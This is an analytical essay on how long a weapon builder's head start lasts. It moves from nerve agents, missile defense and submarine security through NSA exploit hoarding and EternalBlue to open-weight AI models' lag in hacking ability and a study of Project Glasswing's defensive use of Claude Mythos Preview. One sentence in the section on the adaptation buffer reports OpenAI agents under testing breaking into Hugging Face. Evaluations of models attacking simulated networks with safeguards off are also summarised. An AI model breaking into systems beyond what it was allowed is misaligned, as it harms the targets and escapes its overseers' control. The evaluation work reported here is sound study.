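The charcoal filters in existing gas masks stopped nerve agent vapor, though a drop on bare skin could still kill. Atropine, an old drug from deadly nightshade, blocks some effects of the excess acetylcholine that the agent causes. In 1955 Irwin Wilson and Sara Ginsburg of Columbia University introduced a drug that detaches the agent from the enzyme, and British chemists found it independently at about the same time. They succeeded because they understood the enzyme the agent attacks, though none of them had invented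 the weapon.

The drug works poorly against soman, which German chemists discovered in 1944, because soman's bond with the enzyme becomes permanent within minutes. Iraq used tabun against Iranian troops in 1984, nearly half a century after Schrader made it. Masks and drugs existed by then, but they helped only soldiers who had a mask on or got the injection in time.

### Nuclear missiles

The builders of the atomic bomb had no defense against it. At a 1946 Senate hearing, a senator asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, what instrument could find one hidden in a city. Oppenheimer answered that it would take a screwdriver, to open every crate. That year, the US military began studying how to intercept ballistic missiles.

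Eighty years after building the first atomic bombs, the United States still cannot reliably defend itself against nuclear missiles. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the country has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957 without producing a system that has proved effective against realistic attacks by intercontinental missiles. The report covers only North Korea's missiles, not the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces.

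A missile's rockets burn for three to five minutes. The missile is easy to see during this boost phase, but an interceptor usually has to be launched within about 500 kilometers of the point where it would hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enters the atmosphere in less than a minute.

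The long middle phase gives defenders the most time, but decoys also work best then. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon travels along the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The United States has built nuclear warheads since 1945, so its engineers understand this trick as well as anyone. They still have no dependable way to tell a warhead from a decoy, because the attacker chooses the disguise and the defenders may see it for the first time during the attack.

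The only system that now defends the continental United States against these missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a device about 1.4 meters long, meant to destroy a warhead by crashing into it. The American Physical Society counted 20 interception tests between 1999 and 2024, of which 11 succeeded. The testers scripted the conditions, and in every success they timed the flight so that sunlight lit the target against a dark background. As of 2021 they had never included realistic decoys. The Pentagon's testing office is more favorable and says the system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures.

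In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, Golden Dome, partly to put interceptors in orbit where they could reach missiles during the boost phase. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system like the one in the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost at $185 billion. He told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). AP (2026) reported that the CBO described its figure as "one illustrative approach". The Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings.

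The official plan is now more modest than the original order, which covered every kind of attack from every adversary. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a first stage that would use existing equipment to stop a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage with newer technology is due in 2035, and flight tests of the orbiting interceptors are to begin in 2027.

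In mid-November, Golden Dome's deputy director said that a lack of new funding was not a concern, and a Pentagon official said the goal for a first working capability was the summer of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A week later, the White House asked Congress for $5 billion in stopgap money and warned that production could not continue without it, according to Smith's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026).

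The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that even limited missile defenses discourage attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis. A leader who expects defenses to stop some missiles may decide not to fire any, but could also build more. The American Physical Society's group says that US defenses have given Russia and China reasons to build more.

### The navy that hunts its own submarines

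Many US nuclear missiles are on submarines, which survive by staying hidden. The first missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, and the Navy at first gave little thought to whether an enemy might find it. Rozmus, who helped set up the Navy's later submarine security program, recalls in the history *SSBN Security* that until 1968 the orders for Atlantic submarines ranked staying hidden third, after staying in radio contact and keeping the missiles ready.

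By then the Soviet Union was building many more submarines. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, studied whether the American submarines could survive and found that nobody had enough data to tell. It added that nobody could sensibly design countermeasures either, because the physics of many possible detection methods was so poorly understood. The United States had built these submarines and operated them for most of a decade without knowing how easily they could be detected.

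John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, responded in 1968 by proposing a separate program to look for ways to find American missile submarines. The Navy already employed people who hunted Soviet submarines with much the same technology, but Foster wanted separate teams that would compete. If the same people worked on attack and defense, he wrote, "there might be a tendency to gravitate to one position" at the expense of the other.

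The Navy gave the technical work to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. *APL's Submarine Security Program*, by Holmboe and Seymour, describes the laboratory's method. The researchers considered any way of detecting a submarine that the laws of physics allow, whether or not spies had seen the Soviets try it. For each possible clue, such as noise, magnetism or a disturbance in the water, they identified what they did not know, built instruments and tested them at sea, often on American submarines. If a clue proved usable, they changed the submarine or its tactics. If not, they recorded the result, and they came back to old ideas as technology improved.

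Rozmus lists the weaknesses the studies found: particular tones in the submarines' noise, sudden sounds, traces left in the wake, and habits in raising periscopes and masts. The program, Rozmus says, developed a countermeasure or a new tactic for each. In the mid-1980s another round of studies found serious problems in the operating plans, which assumed that a nuclear war would begin without warning and consist of a single exchange. No one had asked how the submarines would fare if a long conventional war came first.

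The program's researchers had studied how an enemy might detect a submarine but had not properly considered what would happen if an enemy read its secret orders. John Walker, a Navy man who spied for the Soviet Union, had spent three years in the Norfolk center that controlled submarine operations.

Rozmus and Holmboe both worked on the program. Much of the evidence for its success remains secret, so outsiders cannot check how much safer it made the submarines. The program has been cheap by military standards, at roughly $30 million a year according to the U.S. Navy budget document *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2014). The search continues, and Military Times (2026) reported that the Navy wants new ways to counter drone swarms and AI-enabled surveillance aimed at its nuclear facilities.

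### Why some defenses worked and others did not

| Weapon | Builder's defense at first use | Who produced one | How long it took | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-jamming foil | Better radar on the way | Germany, the target | Weeks for a partial answer, months for a better one | Aircraft move faster than foil, and radar can change wavelength |
| Magnetic mine | None ready in Britain by 1939 | Britain, once it was the target | About six months from the first German mines | An intact German mine |
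| Nerve agents | Masks, but no full treatment | US and British chemists, for treatment | About 18 years from discovery | Knowledge of the enzyme |
| Nuclear missiles | None | Nobody, reliably | 80 years so far | – |

The magnetic mine was triggered only by a ship's magnetism, and defenders could remove most of that. A degaussing cable protects a ship from every magnetic mine with that kind of trigger, so the defender does not need twice as many cables when the attacker lays twice as many mines. Clearing mines is much less favorable to the defender, since it can take up to 200 times as long as laying them. The pressure mine was harder to defeat because a ship cannot move without pushing water aside. A city cannot be protected from missiles by removing a signature, since the attacker already knows where the city is.

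Defenders who can't hide the target have to stop each attack separately, and then D/A, the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's, becomes important. A US ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million, and the planned tactic is to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. Suppose that a missile releases one warhead and ten balloons that the defenders can't tell apart from it. Firing four interceptors at each of the 11 objects takes

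11 × 4 = 44 interceptors

which is every interceptor the United States has, at a cost of about $3.1 billion. The ten balloons account for $2.8 billion of that. Even if the attacker spent $10 million on developing and making them, the ratio for adding the balloons would be 280.

Interceptors in orbit try to avoid the decoy problem by striking before the missile releases anything, but they have a different one. They circle the Earth, so nearly all of them are in the wrong place at any given moment. The CBO assumed that stopping up to ten missiles launched together would take about 7,800 armed satellites, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* gives the 20-year cost of that part of the system as $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile. If the attacker pays $200 million for a missile,

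D/A = 74,300 ÷ 200 ≈ 370

A bigger constellation would not improve the ratio of interceptors to missiles much. The American Physical Society's group calculated that stopping one slow-burning North Korean missile would take at least 400 orbiting interceptors, and stopping a salvo of ten would take about 4,000. For a faster-burning missile, the numbers were 1,600 and 16,000.

The exact ratio depends on uncertain assumptions. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert who supports better defenses, told reporters that the CBO had to guess the number and type of interceptors. Cheaper satellites would lower the cost, but *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) found that constellations would still need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, plus replacements as old ones fell out of orbit. The paper also judged that Russia and China could easily field effective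 countermeasures.

A defender can sometimes succeed even when defense costs much more than attack. The US economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could in principle outspend it even at a cost ratio of 370 to 1, but it has no such margin over China. A defender may also reasonably spend far more than the attacker to save a city.

Defenders also differ in how many failures they can tolerate. Britain kept fighting while mines sank some of its merchant ships, and Germany's air defenses were useful even though they shot down only a few percent of the bombers on each raid. In April 2024, Israel, the United States and their partners intercepted perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the Iranian ballistic missiles that came within reach. About ten struck their targets and did little damage, so the defense succeeded, but it would have been a disaster if even one had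 carried a nuclear warhead to a city.

The test record shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose that each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, as in the 11 successes out of 20, and that one miss does not make another more likely. If four interceptors go after each warhead, the chance that all four miss is

0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percent. Against ten warheads, the chance of stopping every one is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66 percent. The defenders would have fired 40 of their 44 interceptors, met no decoys, and still had a one in three chance of losing a city. The real odds are probably worse. If the interceptors share a design flaw, or all aim at the same balloon, firing more of them does not help.

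### How much a few famous cases can prove

These cases show that building a weapon does not guarantee the ability to defeat it. Britain had Window in 1942 but no defense against it, and no nuclear power has a reliable defense against a large missile attack. But the cases include too little comparison with non-builders to show whether builders are more likely to find a defense.

The sample is also skewed. Historians write about weapons that caused alarm, which tend to be those that nobody could stop at first. If an army finds an easy defense against its own new weapon, it may never deploy the weapon, and few people will hear of it. Most of these cases come from one war, in which the countries had similar science and spied on each other constantly. Britain counts as the builder of the magnetic mine only if its 1918 design and Germany's 1939 design are the same weapon.

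Political scientists have argued for decades about whether weapons inherently favor attack or defense. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and that technology and geography largely determine which is easier. Jack Levy objected in 1984 that scholars defined the offense-defense balance in too many ways for it to be of much use in a theory. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber examined railroads, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and concluded that the balance poorly explained when states went to war and who won.

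Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) puts much more weight on how armies use their weapons. For most of the First World War, attackers on the Western Front gained little ground and suffered enormous casualties. In the spring of 1918, German troops broke through with largely the same technology, by using short, intense bombardments and small groups that moved from cover to cover. The balance between attack and defense therefore cannot depend on the weapons alone.

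Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defended the idea in 1998 by narrowing it. They defined the balance as a ratio of costs between two particular countries, assuming each makes the best use of its forces. They included geography and the size of those forces as well as technology. On this definition, a ratio of 370 would describe a contest between the United States and North Korea under stated assumptions, and it could change if either side found a better tactic.

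The ratio can also change with the amount that both sides spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe consider an army that has to hold a long border. While both armies are small, the attacker can use extra troops to push through gaps in the line. Once the defender has enough troops to close the gaps, further growth on both sides helps the defense. Orbiting interceptors don't seem to have such a turning point, because each additional missile in a salvo requires hundreds more interceptors.

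## How long does a builder's head start last?

Britain had less of a lead with its radar-jamming foil than it believed, because German engineers had already thought of it. The most modest version of the builder's advantage also depends on a lead. A developer sees a dangerous ability in its own model before other people have it, and can use that lead to prepare. This works only if the lead is longer than it takes to put a defense in place.

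### The adaptation buffer

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the biggest spenders tend to reach each new ability first and how everyone else gets it later. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more groups can afford it. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead.

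The cost of training an AI system can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving about every six months. If the cost of a dangerous ability fell at the same rate, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget could afford it about three and a half years later. The wait would be much shorter if another rich developer caught up and published its model's weights.

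*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, calls a builder's head start an *adaptation buffer*. Toner argues that governments cannot keep any given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone for long. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. She would rather use the time to protect likely targets, for instance by helping utilities rework their security or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that restricting who has an ability becomes less feasible as more developers emerge, so societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread.

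The buffer is long enough if

L > t₁ + t₂ + t₃

where L is the time from when people clearly foresee the danger to when attackers get the ability, and the other three terms are the times needed to devise a defense, produce it and install it. Toner suggests lengthening L at both ends, by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying their spread a little. A long L is still useless if nobody finishes the work in time, as Britain found with the magnetic mine.

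Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, may favor attackers so heavily that even a better model would not help defenders enough. Toner also limits the argument to people misusing AI and is much less hopeful about AI systems that escape control. In that case the developer's lead may provide no buffer, since the attacker is its own model and already has the ability. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

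### Secret flaws and "nobody but us"

Intelligence agencies have long relied on similar leads in software. When the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the vendor, which will fix it for everybody, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Secrecy seems safe to US officials when they think no adversary could find or exploit the flaw, which they then call *NOBUS*, short for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit.

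Anyone who finds a software flaw can usually use it, so whoever keeps one secret is betting that nobody else will find it. The White House has a process for deciding whether to keep flaws secret, and the rules it published in November 2017 tell officials to consider how likely other people are to discover the flaw.

Two research groups tried to measure that likelihood in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organization, obtained a private group's records of more than 200 exploits for *zero-days*, flaws that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the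 collection.

At that rate, the chance that a single flaw stays exclusive for seven years is

(1 − 0.057)⁷ ≈ 0.66

or about 66 percent. Now suppose that an agency holds 100 flaws and that the discovery of one does not affect the others. The chance of keeping them all for just one year is

0.943¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

so the agency has a 99.7 percent chance of losing at least one. Even with 12 flaws, it has roughly an even chance of losing one within the year. Officials could judge every flaw sensibly and still be almost sure to lose part of the collection.

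The 66 percent is probably too optimistic, because a constant rate of 5.7 percent a year would give flaws an average life of about 17 years, far longer than the 6.9 years Ablon and Bogart estimated.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were found independently by two or more people within a year. At 20 percent a year, a flaw would have a 21 percent chance of remaining known only to its first finder for seven years.

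The difference may come from the samples. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported to vendors, often after many researchers had searched the same popular programs. The RAND flaws came from one skilled group that had chosen them for their usefulness and kept them secret. Neither sample can be used to estimate how often a rival agency finds a flaw and also keeps it secret, which should worry the NSA most.

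AI will probably make rediscovery more common because people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries in cryptography also suggest this.

### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

Someone can also steal an agency's knowledge of a secret flaw. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows file sharing, let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

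In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. By early 2017 the NSA had reason to think the group had the agency's EternalBlue exploit and warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. On May 12 somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread itself, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals and clinics had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

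On June 27 Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter others that already had Microsoft's fix, so one computer without the fix could endanger a whole network.

The NSA's lead had been more than long enough for Microsoft to write a fix and for most users to install it, but the agency spent nearly all of that time using the flaw. Once Microsoft had the fix, the main delay was in getting it installed. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and NotPetya struck 105 days after. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the WannaCry victims it could see were running Windows 7, for which the fix had been available since March.

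The NSA may have lost exclusive use of some of its hacking tools even before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack, in which case the NSA lost part of its lead by using the tools.

### The lag of open-weight models

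An AI developer's lead over the general public ends when someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so measurements of this lead also give a good idea of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. On that index, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

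The lag on hacking has been similar or somewhat longer. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On cyber tasks, CAISI found that it performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier, and overall about as well as one from six months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives a four-month lag on short tasks that test particular skills, but on simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

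Averages can hide a large gap in the most dangerous skills. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing in an average of 20 cases, but Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did better at breaking into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. The simulation had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

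Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry compared its scores with those of earlier closed models and put the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter lag, reporting that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits arrived within five months of its announcement. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in the comparison. It also counted from the announcement of one model, whereas Barry used an index of many tests.

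A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

Release dates also understate how long the developer has had the ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to outside users in April from an earlier, weaker internal version. Anyone with access to the internal version could have started preparing sooner. But weights are files, and a thief who copied them could end the lead in a day, much as the Shadow Brokers ended the NSA's.

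The leading models have meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a better-protected simulated network in which the testers had not deliberately left a way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can do the same will probably appear in the first half of 2027.

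### Whether a few months is enough

Half a year is plenty of time to write a fix for most software flaws, but users also have to install it before an attacker can work out what it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured how quickly an attacker could work out what a fix repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its fixes before the update containing them reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published code and asked it to attack the current version of Firefox.

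The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments. They allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite around $100,000 spent on computing.

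Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one release may not reach users for seven days, several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw, so a developer that finds more flaws also gives them more of these opportunities unless it keeps the fixes private until they are ready to ship. Many hospitals and factories update their machines far less often than once a week.

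Access matters too, because the developer with the lead is rarely the one that has to repair the software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and defenders in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates, which organizations can correct without advanced AI.

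Some people think the concern about the buffer is exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. After GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, Lambert had seen little evidence of much change. Then a wave of serious flaws came to light in what people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

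The relative calm after GLM-5.3's release is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had the intervening months to prepare, and some had early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders will both get better tools, and it is not obvious which side this helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favor attackers at first and defenders later. They applied this reasoning to software as well as to their example of armies on a long border.

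A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

100 × p × (1 − p)

usable flaws. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 that it can use. At 50 percent it has 25. At 90 percent the number is back down to 9, and at 99 percent it is about 1. Better tools first give the attacker more to work with, and then the defender begins to run out of flaws to miss.

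A head start lets the defender avoid the peak of this curve. If the defender moves from 10 to 90 percent while the attacker is still at 10, the number of usable flaws falls from 9 to 1. It rises back to 9 as the attacker catches up, but never reaches 25.

The calculation assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models and find many of the same flaws, the defender does even better, because each repair is more likely to remove a flaw the attacker has found. Frequent rediscovery therefore helps a company that fixes flaws, although it hurts an agency that hoards them.

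At least one program, the data-transfer library curl, may already be near the favorable end of the curve. Curl is heavily checked, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before they tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Most software has had much less scrutiny. The calculation also counts a flaw as gone as soon as the defender finds it. If users install fixes for only 80 percent of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker can still use 20 flaws even after both sides have found all 100. Programmers also keep adding new flaws as they write new code.

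## What happened when software defenders got the strongest AI first?

Defenders who can search for flaws with a better model than any attacker has should be able to repair many of them first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to defend their own products and open-source software. Anthropic kept the model off the market. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. The model became able to hack as its reasoning about code improved, although Anthropic had not trained it to do so. For a few months, no other company sold a comparable model. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and the best Chinese model tested scored 21.

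Glasswing tests the weakest form of the builder's advantage, because the defenders were trying to protect the model's likely targets, not to stop or break the model itself.

### How Mosk measured the effect

Companies normally choose their own security tools, and those that buy the best ones probably differ from the rest in other ways. With Glasswing, Anthropic chose who got the model, and its terms had barred companies under Chinese control from using any of its models since September 2025. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) treated this as a natural experiment, in which an event splits subjects into groups without the researcher's involvement.

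Mosk, who works at Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026. Most of the data came from the CVE list, an international catalog that gives each published flaw a number. The main comparison is between the 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms, among them Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Before the launch a Glasswing firm averaged about 29 flaws a month, far more than most of the Chinese firms, so Mosk compared proportional growth instead of raw numbers. Measured in logarithms, the result was

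growth at Glasswing firms − growth at Chinese firms = 0.784

The Glasswing firms disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19) as they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend, or about 36 more per firm each month.

Chinese law makes vendors report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can tell foreigners. If Beijing had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the model would have looked more useful than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published about 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46. Mosk also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, so the two groups do not seem to have been diverging already.

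A second comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not members at the launch, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The increase relative to these firms was only about 40 percent. Mosk had to end this comparison in May because Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organizations on June 2 without naming them. The early estimates against Chinese firms were modest too, about 27 percent in the first month of access and 68 percent in the second, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference.

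Part of the doubling may reflect access to Anthropic's models in general, because the Glasswing firms could also use its public models, which the Chinese firms could not. When Mosk separated out the period after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 percent.

### What changed at the firms with access

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The additional flaws also included many mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The number of flaws found by firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. The typical delay between reserving a catalog number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were finding new flaws, not just clearing out old reports.

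Outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties for reporting flaws, adjusted quickly. Mosk followed about 7,200 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025. But if the launch caused the rest, companies that never had the model also benefited from it, because the researchers it displaced started examining their code.

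Anthropic contributed almost nothing to these results. It went from one disclosed flaw a month to about three, and leaving it out of the sample slightly raises the estimate. Microsoft, which had not built the model, went from about 100 flaws a month to nearly 600 by the summer. Access to the model and control over the code seem to have mattered, and Anthropic could have given any company access.

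Repairs kept pace, at least for the flaws that became public. The Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to vendors, records how long each vendor takes to ship a fix. Glasswing firms took no longer after the launch than before, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The groups that package open-source software into versions of Linux still delivered fixes for flaws in these firms' software in a median of one day.

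Mosk could not see whether users installed any of these fixes. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because WannaCry mostly struck computers for which a fix had been available for two months.

Nor could Mosk see flaws that firms had found but not yet published. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to around 13 × 36 ≈ 470 a month, and at that rate they would need

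10,000 ÷ 470 ≈ 21 months

to publish them all. The two figures don't cover exactly the same organizations, and firms rarely publish flaws in their internal systems. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even so, there was probably a long queue that Mosk's repair times leave out.

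### Whether attackers used the extra disclosures

Publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, so doubling the number of disclosures could have helped them. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, though Mosk could compare it only with the large non-Chinese firms. Before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

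Those results are less encouraging than the fall of two thirds sounds. If firms publish 2.2 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share drops to

1 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.45

of its old level. That is a fall of 55 percent without a single attack prevented. Mosk calls this dilution. It is almost built in, because people often discover a zero-day by noticing an attack, while a flaw that turns up in a scan of the code is usually one that nobody was using.

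If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It had not fallen in Mosk's data, but the test was weak because the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably prepared many of them before April. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk describes even the drop in the exploited share as "suggestive rather than established".

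The firmer finding is that hundreds of extra disclosures a month did not set off a visible wave of attacks within three months. Conditions favored defenders, though, because attackers had no model comparable to Mythos Preview for most of that period. They have since gained one in GLM-5.3. Researchers kept publishing demonstration attacks, and the number of Glasswing flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. That was roughly in line with the rise in disclosures, so attackers had more material to work with, even if they did not use it.

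### The dispute over Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software. Small groups of volunteers maintain much of this software, and companies everywhere build products on it. Anthropic tracks its findings on a public dashboard and in a ledger that lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so outsiders can check the details once Anthropic publishes them.

The security company VulnCheck thinks the ledger shows a failure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity pointed out that of Anthropic's 37,966 findings as of November 2, it had marked only 217 as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates of flaws already reported or found. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Garrity had also tracked 442 CVE entries crediting Anthropic, and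 attackers had exploited only two of those flaws.

The counts are accurate, but they describe very different things:

| Count on November 2, 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 6,009 that the firms judged real and 367 that they did not |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 directly from Anthropic |
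| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, as far as Anthropic knew |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | Findings with that status |

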